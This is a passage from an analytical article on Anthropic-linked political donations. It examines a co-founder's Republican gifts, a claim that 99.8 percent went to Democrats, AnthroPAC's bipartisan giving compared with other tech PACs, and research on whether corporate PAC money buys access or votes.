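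Shultz also searched state records and found $5,300 from Brown to Blackburn's campaign for governor. The campaign received it on September 7, a month after she won the Republican nomination. Other Anthropic executives and employees had given to her in late June, several of them in the same week, which may mean there was a fundraiser. Another $25,000, to Project Red TX, which recruits Republicans for local offices in Texas, probably came from Brown. The donor's name, middle initial, employer and city match Brown's, but he gave his occupation as "engineer".

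Brown's political giving changed only recently. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) traced three federal gifts from him before 2026: $35 to Senator Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a Virginia Democrat in 2021 and $2,900 to Carrick Flynn, an Oregon Democrat, in 2022. Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans in April 2026 and made more than half a dozen maximum donations that month. She is an entrepreneur, so tallies based on donors' employers do not count her as an Anthropic employee.

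Shultz sees the gifts as part of an effort to repair Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration, and Brown reportedly acted as a go-between in that effort. The timing fits this view, since the Pentagon had moved to label the company a supply-chain risk in late February and Anthropic sued in March. But Brown's political views may also have changed, and the couple had reportedly told people in private that they were allies of the Republican Party. In either case, the money was his own and is no better evidence of the company's politics than Ziegler's $790,000 for a Democrat.

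### The claim that 99.8 percent went to Democrats

When AnthroPAC launched, Anthropic's only reported political gift was the $20 million to Public First Action, which is not a party organization. Critics who doubted that the PAC would be bipartisan nevertheless claimed that 99.8 percent of more than $200 million in Anthropic donations had gone to Democrats.

The number is probably an updated version of one in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*, an article that appears to date from September 2025. The article is open about whose money it counts, which is that of Anthropic's chief executive, board members and investors over several election cycles. It gives these amounts:

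| Donor | Link to Anthropic | Gifts to Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Early investor | $38 million |
| Reed Hastings | Board member from May 2025 | More than $20 million |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Investor from 2021 | $5.6 million |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | More than $214,000 |

These total about $64 million. The article also names former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt but gives no amount for him, and it doesn't break down the remaining $110 million. Amodei is the only person in the table who worked at Anthropic, and his gifts make up about an eighth of 1 percent of the $174 million.

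Some of the money has almost no connection to Anthropic. Bankman-Fried's $5.6 million went to Joe Biden's 2020 campaign, before the company existed. Hastings made his gifts before he joined the board. Counting investors' money also produces odd results for other companies. Marc Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI, so the same method would count his gifts to Leading the Future as OpenAI donations.

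The 99.8 percent is harder to check than the total because the Washington Examiner's article gives no figure for gifts to Republicans, which any percentage would require. A very high Democratic share is believable for the investors the article names, who are well-known Democratic donors, but the claim is false as a statement about donations by Anthropic.

A fairer test would look only at Anthropic's employees, and its results support the critics more. Leaving out AnthroPAC, Transformer lists $4.93 million in personal gifts from employees. If the money for Public First counts as Democratic, since nearly all of it went to that side, Democrats and the super PACs supporting them received about 98 percent. Including Brown's $250,000 gift to the Senate Leadership Fund lowers the share to 93 percent. Both percentages depend on which recipients the tracker follows, and much of the money was for a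 Democratic primary. But critics who said that Anthropic's staff mostly give to Democrats would have been right, at least about large gifts connected with AI.

### Whether AnthroPAC's balance answers the critics

AnthroPAC gave slightly more to Republican candidates than to Democratic ones, although skeptics had expected it to favor Democrats. About half of its biggest donors had personally supported Democrats, so this result was not certain in advance.

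AnthroPAC's giving does much less to answer the wider complaint about money linked to Anthropic, because the amounts are small. AnthroPAC gave $144,000 to clearly Republican candidates and committees. If the critics were right that 99.8 percent of $200 million in donations went to Democrats, adding all of AnthroPAC's giving and Brown's $250,000 would reduce the Democratic share to 99.6 percent.

AnthroPAC's contributions are better evidence of how Anthropic wants to deal with the two parties than its employees' own gifts are, because the law lets a company control its PAC's choices, while employees choose for themselves where their own money goes. But the PAC's even split is weak evidence of the sympathies of Anthropic's executives, because the company could have pleased its Republican critics with $144,000 of its employees' money whatever the executives thought of them.

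## How AnthroPAC compares with other corporate PACs, and what such giving achieves

An even split between the parties is ordinary for a corporate PAC. In the 2022 midterm cycle, corporate PACs gave 55 percent of their candidate money to Republicans and 45 percent to Democrats, based on the totals in the FEC's *PAC Table 2* (2023). Almost 95 percent went to incumbents. AnthroPAC split its candidate money slightly more evenly, with 52.5 percent going to Republicans, and gave a slightly larger share to incumbents, who received almost all of it.

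### The PACs of Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon

| PAC | Period | Amount | Campaigns | Republican share | Share to sitting members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnthroPAC | From April 2026 | $198,250 to candidates | 81 | 52.5% | 99% or 100% |
| Meta | January 2025 to mid-October 2026 | $272,500 to candidates | 91 | 50.5% | 100% |
| Microsoft, larger recipients only | January 2025 to April 2026 | $302,000 to candidates | 60 | 61% | 100% |
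| Microsoft | 2025 | $800,000 to candidates and committees | No breakdown | No breakdown | No breakdown |
| Google | 2025 | $883,500 to candidates and committees | No breakdown | No breakdown | No breakdown |
| Amazon | 2025 | $883,500 to candidates and committees | No breakdown | No breakdown | No breakdown |

The amounts are only roughly comparable because they cover different periods. The last three rows come from the FEC's (2026) ranking of the 50 corporate PACs that gave the most in 2025. The ranking does not break down contributions by party or type of recipient, so those figures would have to come from each PAC's itemized reports.

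The Meta row is a count from Citation Needed's list, which combines the PAC's gifts with executives' personal ones. The count includes only gifts to campaigns under the company's name and excludes a few payments in odd amounts, such as $14,886.31, which look more like refunds for unused advertising. The list seems to omit campaigns that received less than $1,000, so the true number of campaigns may be higher. The first Microsoft row, also from Citation Needed, covers only campaigns that received at least $4,500 from the PAC and Microsoft executives combined, so including smaller recipients could change its party split.

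OpenAI is not among the FEC's top 50 for 2025. The smallest total on that list was $621,800, so a modest PAC would not appear on it, and neither would one that registered in 2026, as AnthroPAC did. Searching FEC registrations for a committee that names OpenAI as its connected organization would settle whether the company has a PAC. SpaceX, which has an AI division, does have a large PAC, which gave $1,016,500 in 2025, more than Google's or Amazon's.

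AnthroPAC was small beside these committees but larger than the average corporate PAC. The FEC's *Statistical Summary of 12-Month Campaign Activity of the 2025-2026 Election Cycle* (2026) counted 1,648 corporate PACs that raised $205 million in 2025, an average of about $124,000 each. AnthroPAC raised more than three times that average in just over six months. Google's PAC raised $967,882 in 2023 and 2024, according to ProPublica's *Google Llc Netpac*. AnthroPAC raised about two-fifths as much in a quarter of the time, from a far smaller workforce.

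### How closely AnthroPAC's list resembles Meta's

Meta's PAC is the best comparison, because its figures run to about the same date and cover a similar number of people.

| | AnthroPAC | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Senators funded | 29 | 30 |
| Senators not on the 2026 ballot | 18 | 19 |
| Share of Senate money that went to them | 63% | 66% |
| House members funded | 52 | 61 |
| House recipients on Energy and Commerce | 13 | 20 |
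| Republican share of House money | 60% | 48% |
| Republican share of Senate money | 43% | 55% |

Thirty-three of AnthroPAC's 81 recipients also got money from Meta's PAC. If each company had picked members of Congress at random, the overlap would have been about 14. Forty-eight of the 81 got money from Meta's PAC or were among the larger recipients of Microsoft's PAC.

This makes some of AnthroPAC's choices look less distinctive. Meta's PAC concentrated even more on members of the Energy and Commerce Committee, so AnthroPAC's many gifts to them may not reflect an interest in AI safety. Michael Baumgartner, whose bill to override state AI laws conflicts with Anthropic's position, got money from all three companies and may simply be someone technology PACs usually fund. But four of the six recipients who sponsored chip export bills (Jim Banks, Bill Huizenga, Brian Mast and Pete Ricketts) got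 nothing from Meta's PAC for their campaigns. AnthroPAC may have sought out Republicans who work on chips, though four people are too few to prove it.

The two PACs leaned in opposite directions in each chamber, but each gave nearly equal amounts to the two parties overall. Meta's Republican and Democratic totals were $2,500 apart. Managers of corporate PACs may often aim for a balanced total and care less about balance within each chamber.

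AnthroPAC gave 60 percent of its House money to Republicans, which is normal for a corporate PAC when Republicans control the House. In 2023 and 2024, when they also held the majority, corporate PACs gave Republicans 58 percent of their House money, according to the FEC's *PAC Table 2* (2025). In the previous two years, under a Democratic majority, the figure was 53 percent.

AnthroPAC's Senate money was more unusual. Corporate PACs gave Republicans 65 percent of their Senate money in the 2022 cycle, while AnthroPAC gave them 43 percent. The FEC's table for the 2024 cycle can't be used for this comparison because it appears to contain an error. It reports $1.5 million from corporate PACs to Republican senators over two years, the same figure it gives for membership organizations, while the FEC's *PAC Table 2* (2024) reports $3.3 million for 2023 alone. In 2023, 48 percent of corporate PACs'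 Senate money went to Republicans and 44 percent to Democrats, so AnthroPAC's Democratic lean in the Senate is less extreme than the 2022 figures suggest.

Quiver Quantitative's *Corporate PACs have already spent over $66 million on the 2026 Midterms* gives early totals for ten of the largest corporate PACs, nine of them with amounts for both parties. Among those nine, the Republican share ran from 45 percent at Honeywell to 67 percent at UPS, with a median of 59 percent. The newsletter is from a data vendor and mixes gifts to campaigns and party committees, but AnthroPAC's Republican share would fall well within that range however its gifts were counted.

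AnthroPAC gave $15,000 to each of the four congressional party committees. Microsoft's PAC divided its money less evenly, and by April 2026 it had given $90,000 to the two Democratic committees and $30,000 to the two Republican ones. It was able to give one committee $15,000 several times in a year, probably because party committees have separate accounts for buildings and legal costs, with their own limits.

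### Two accounts of why corporate PACs give

On the access account, a PAC gives so that lawmakers will take its lobbyists' calls. It wants a relationship with whoever holds power, so it gives to both parties and cares little about who wins. On the electoral account, a PAC gives to change who sits in Congress, so it supports candidates who share its views in races where its money might affect the result.

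| | Access account | Electoral account | AnthroPAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting members | Nearly all the money | Newcomers too, if they are allies | At least 80 of 81 recipients |
| Committee members | Those with power over the company's business | Only those who agree with it | 36 of 52 House recipients led a party or sat on a relevant committee |
| Safe seats | As welcome as contested ones | Little or nothing | Most House recipients; about ten candidates were in close races |
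| Politicians not on the ballot | Worth funding | A waste of money | 18 of 29 senators |

AnthroPAC's giving fits the access account in every row of the table. Corporate PACs' giving generally fits it too, while labor union PACs' giving is closer to the electoral account. In the 2022 cycle, union PACs gave 87 percent of their candidate money to Democrats and 17 percent to challengers, while corporate PACs gave 2 percent to challengers.

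Companies describe their giving in similar terms. Microsoft says it has to deal with politicians who hold "a range of views" and is unlikely to agree with any of them on everything. It also rules out contributions in return for an official act, as the bribery laws require. Companies write these statements to reassure the public, but their lists of recipients do show that they give to politicians in both parties.

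In early 2025, Google's PAC gave $5,000 each to a series of House leaders and committee chairs, according to a disclosure posted by NOTUS, a news organization that covers Washington. On March 7, it gave $5,000 each to Brett Guthrie's campaign and his leadership PAC, two months after he became chairman of Energy and Commerce. It did the same for Lisa McClain, the new chair of the House Republican conference. AnthroPAC also gave to both members, but in smaller amounts and only to their campaigns.

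#### Candidates who refuse the money

The pattern in contested races is weaker evidence than it looks, because many Democrats in those races won't take corporate PAC money. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that dozens of Democratic incumbents and candidates had pledged to refuse it. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia has long turned it down. Citation Needed's lists show gifts to Ossoff from individual employees of Meta and Microsoft but none from either company's PAC. AnthroPAC's failure to support Ossoff is therefore little evidence of whether its managers wanted Democrats to hold the seat.

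Candidates who refuse corporate PAC money can still receive it indirectly. Spotlight PA found that these candidates, especially in the closest races, rely on leadership PACs that accept it. AnthroPAC gave $25,000 to Democratic caucus and allied PACs, which also pass money to candidates, and some of it may have reached ones who would have refused a direct contribution. A PAC could therefore help candidates who do not appear on its list of recipients.

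AnthroPAC's gifts to leadership PACs went mostly to Republicans, as far as the PACs' owners are known. Citation Needed identifies Alabama First PAC as belonging to Senator Katie Britt of Alabama and Winning for America PAC as belonging to Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri, both Republicans. If Fongress PAC and Wild and Wonderful PAC are also Republican, as seems likely, at least 49.4 percent of AnthroPAC's total giving went to the Republican side.

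#### Giving to allies for access

The two accounts are more compatible than they appear in the table. A company may want access mostly to lawmakers who already agree with it, because they are the ones who will draft a bill, offer an amendment or argue with colleagues. Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found support for this in *Buying Time* (1990), a study of three House committees. Money had little effect on how committee members voted, but it was associated with more work by members who already sympathized with the donors. On that view, it would make sense for AnthroPAC to give to sponsors of chip export bills even though none of them needed the money to win.

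A change of House majority would be a clearer test of motive. If AnthroPAC gives to gain access and Democrats win the House, it should give them a larger share of its House money in 2027 and 2028 and contribute to the new committee chairs. The Republican share of corporate PAC giving rose from 53 to 58 percent after the party won the House in 2022, which suggests that most companies do shift their giving toward a new majority, but only modestly.

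### Whether donors get meetings

The best direct evidence on access comes from *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group that wanted members of Congress to support a bill. The group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. Each office was randomly assigned a request that described the visitors as either donors or constituents.

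Only 2.4 percent of offices made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available to "constituents", compared with 12.5 percent for "donors". When other senior staff are included, "donors" got such meetings three to four times as often. Because the offices that learned about the donations were chosen at random, differences between offices are unlikely to explain the gap.

The percentages represent only about three offices in one group and eight in the other, so the exact ratio is uncertain, though the direction is fairly clear. Most of the offices that heard about the donations still didn't offer a senior person. The experiment also tested individual donors from an activist group, and the requests didn't say how much anyone had given or to whom. It shows that a reputation for giving can help donors meet senior people, but it doesn't show what a company's PAC would gain from a $2,500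 cheque.

### Whether money follows power

*How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* (Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall, 2018) examines how donations to a politician change when the politician's job changes. It uses more than 440,000 observations of committee assignments and contributions from 99 state legislative chambers between 1988 and 2014. The paper compares the same legislator before and after gaining a post, using legislators whose posts didn't change as a baseline. This removes fixed differences between legislators, such as charm or a wealthy district.

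Interest groups gave more to legislators who joined the committees that regulated them. They also gave considerable sums to legislators who gained procedural power, such as control over which bills come up for a vote. Fouirnaies and Hall call this "indirect access", since a legislative leader may know nothing about an industry and still decide whether its bill advances. AnthroPAC's gifts to party whips and caucus chairs with no record on AI would fit this idea.

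Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer found the reverse effect in Congress in *Money in Exile* (2016). When a party loses many seats, it also loses places on committees, and its most junior members have to give up their committee seats. The industries those committees oversee cut their contributions to the departing members and gave to new committee members from the other party. The departing members' opinions presumably hadn't changed, so the donors had been giving to them because of their committee seats.

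Both studies show what donors want, but they can't show that donors get it, because a company could keep funding committee members for years out of habit or for fear of being the only one not giving.

### Whether money changes votes

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, 2003) argues that if contributions bought policy, companies would spend far more on them, given the billions of dollars at stake in federal decisions. The paper reviews about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes against the donors' interests. The paper's own analysis of voting records also finds little effect after accounting for legislators' parties and constituents.

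The main difficulty in this research is that PACs often give to people who already agree with them. A senator who takes money from banks and votes with banks might have voted that way without the money. Studies that ignore this will find influence where there is none. Later critics focused on the opposite problem, that a weak study can miss a real effect.

Thomas Stratmann (2005) pooled the results of much the same literature and rejected the conclusion that contributions have no effect. In a separate meta-analysis, Douglas Roscoe and Shannon Jenkins (2005) estimated that contributions mattered in about a third of the votes studied. Stratmann's earlier *Can Special Interests Buy Congressional Votes?* (2002) compared two House votes, in 1991 and 1998, on repealing limits on banks, to address the problem that donors may give to members who already agree with them. Many of the same members voted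 both times, so Stratmann could test whether those whose donations had changed also changed their votes. A member who received an extra $10,000 from banks was about eight percentage points more likely to vote for repeal, and junior members responded more than senior ones.

Research on companies' profits is similarly divided. Pat Akey's *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (2015) found that after close congressional elections, the share prices of firms that had backed the winner did about 3 percent better than those of firms that had backed the loser. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch's *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020) used a similar design, included state elections, and found no evidence that firms gained. The later result is hard to reconcile with the idea that contributions routinely buy large favors, but it doesn't rule out small or occasional ones.

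### What $1,000 to $3,500 from a new PAC could achieve

AnthroPAC's gifts were small compared with what its recipients raised. The typical House member received $898,300 from PACs between 2021 and 2026, according to contributions.fyi, and even a $3,500 gift is about 0.4 percent of that. For the typical senator, money from all PACs made up only about 4 percent of the total raised.

Stratmann's estimate is a rough upper limit on the effect on votes. If it applied to AI and the effect grew in proportion to the money, a $3,500 gift would raise the chance of a favorable vote by just under three percentage points. But the estimate is for money from a whole industry on an issue where the industry's position was clear. In AI policy, Anthropic and other technology companies often want different things, and the same member may take money from several of them. Congress had also held few votes on AI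 that the money could influence.

The findings on access probably carry over better, since donors in the Kalla and Broockman experiment didn't have to state an amount. But Anthropic's lobbyists were already getting meetings in both chambers when AnthroPAC began giving. A company at the center of a national dispute over AI can get meetings without contributing $2,500. The money might matter more with junior members who don't follow AI closely, or at fundraising events, where a lobbyist can talk to several lawmakers in an evening.

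Older PACs also have a history of giving, which AnthroPAC lacked in 2026. Snyder (1992) argued in *Long-Term Investing in Politicians* that PACs give to the same legislators year after year because trust takes time to build. On that view, a first gift mostly introduces the PAC to the legislator, and its value depends on whether more gifts follow.

AnthroPAC's future contributions will depend partly on Anthropic's employees. Zhao Li (2018) found in *How Internal Constraints Shape Interest Group Activities* that donors to PACs seeking access to both parties, who are often partisans, give less when the PAC supports the party they oppose. AnthroPAC may face that problem, because about half of its biggest donors had also given to Democrats on their own. Its reports for 2027 will show how many of them gave again.
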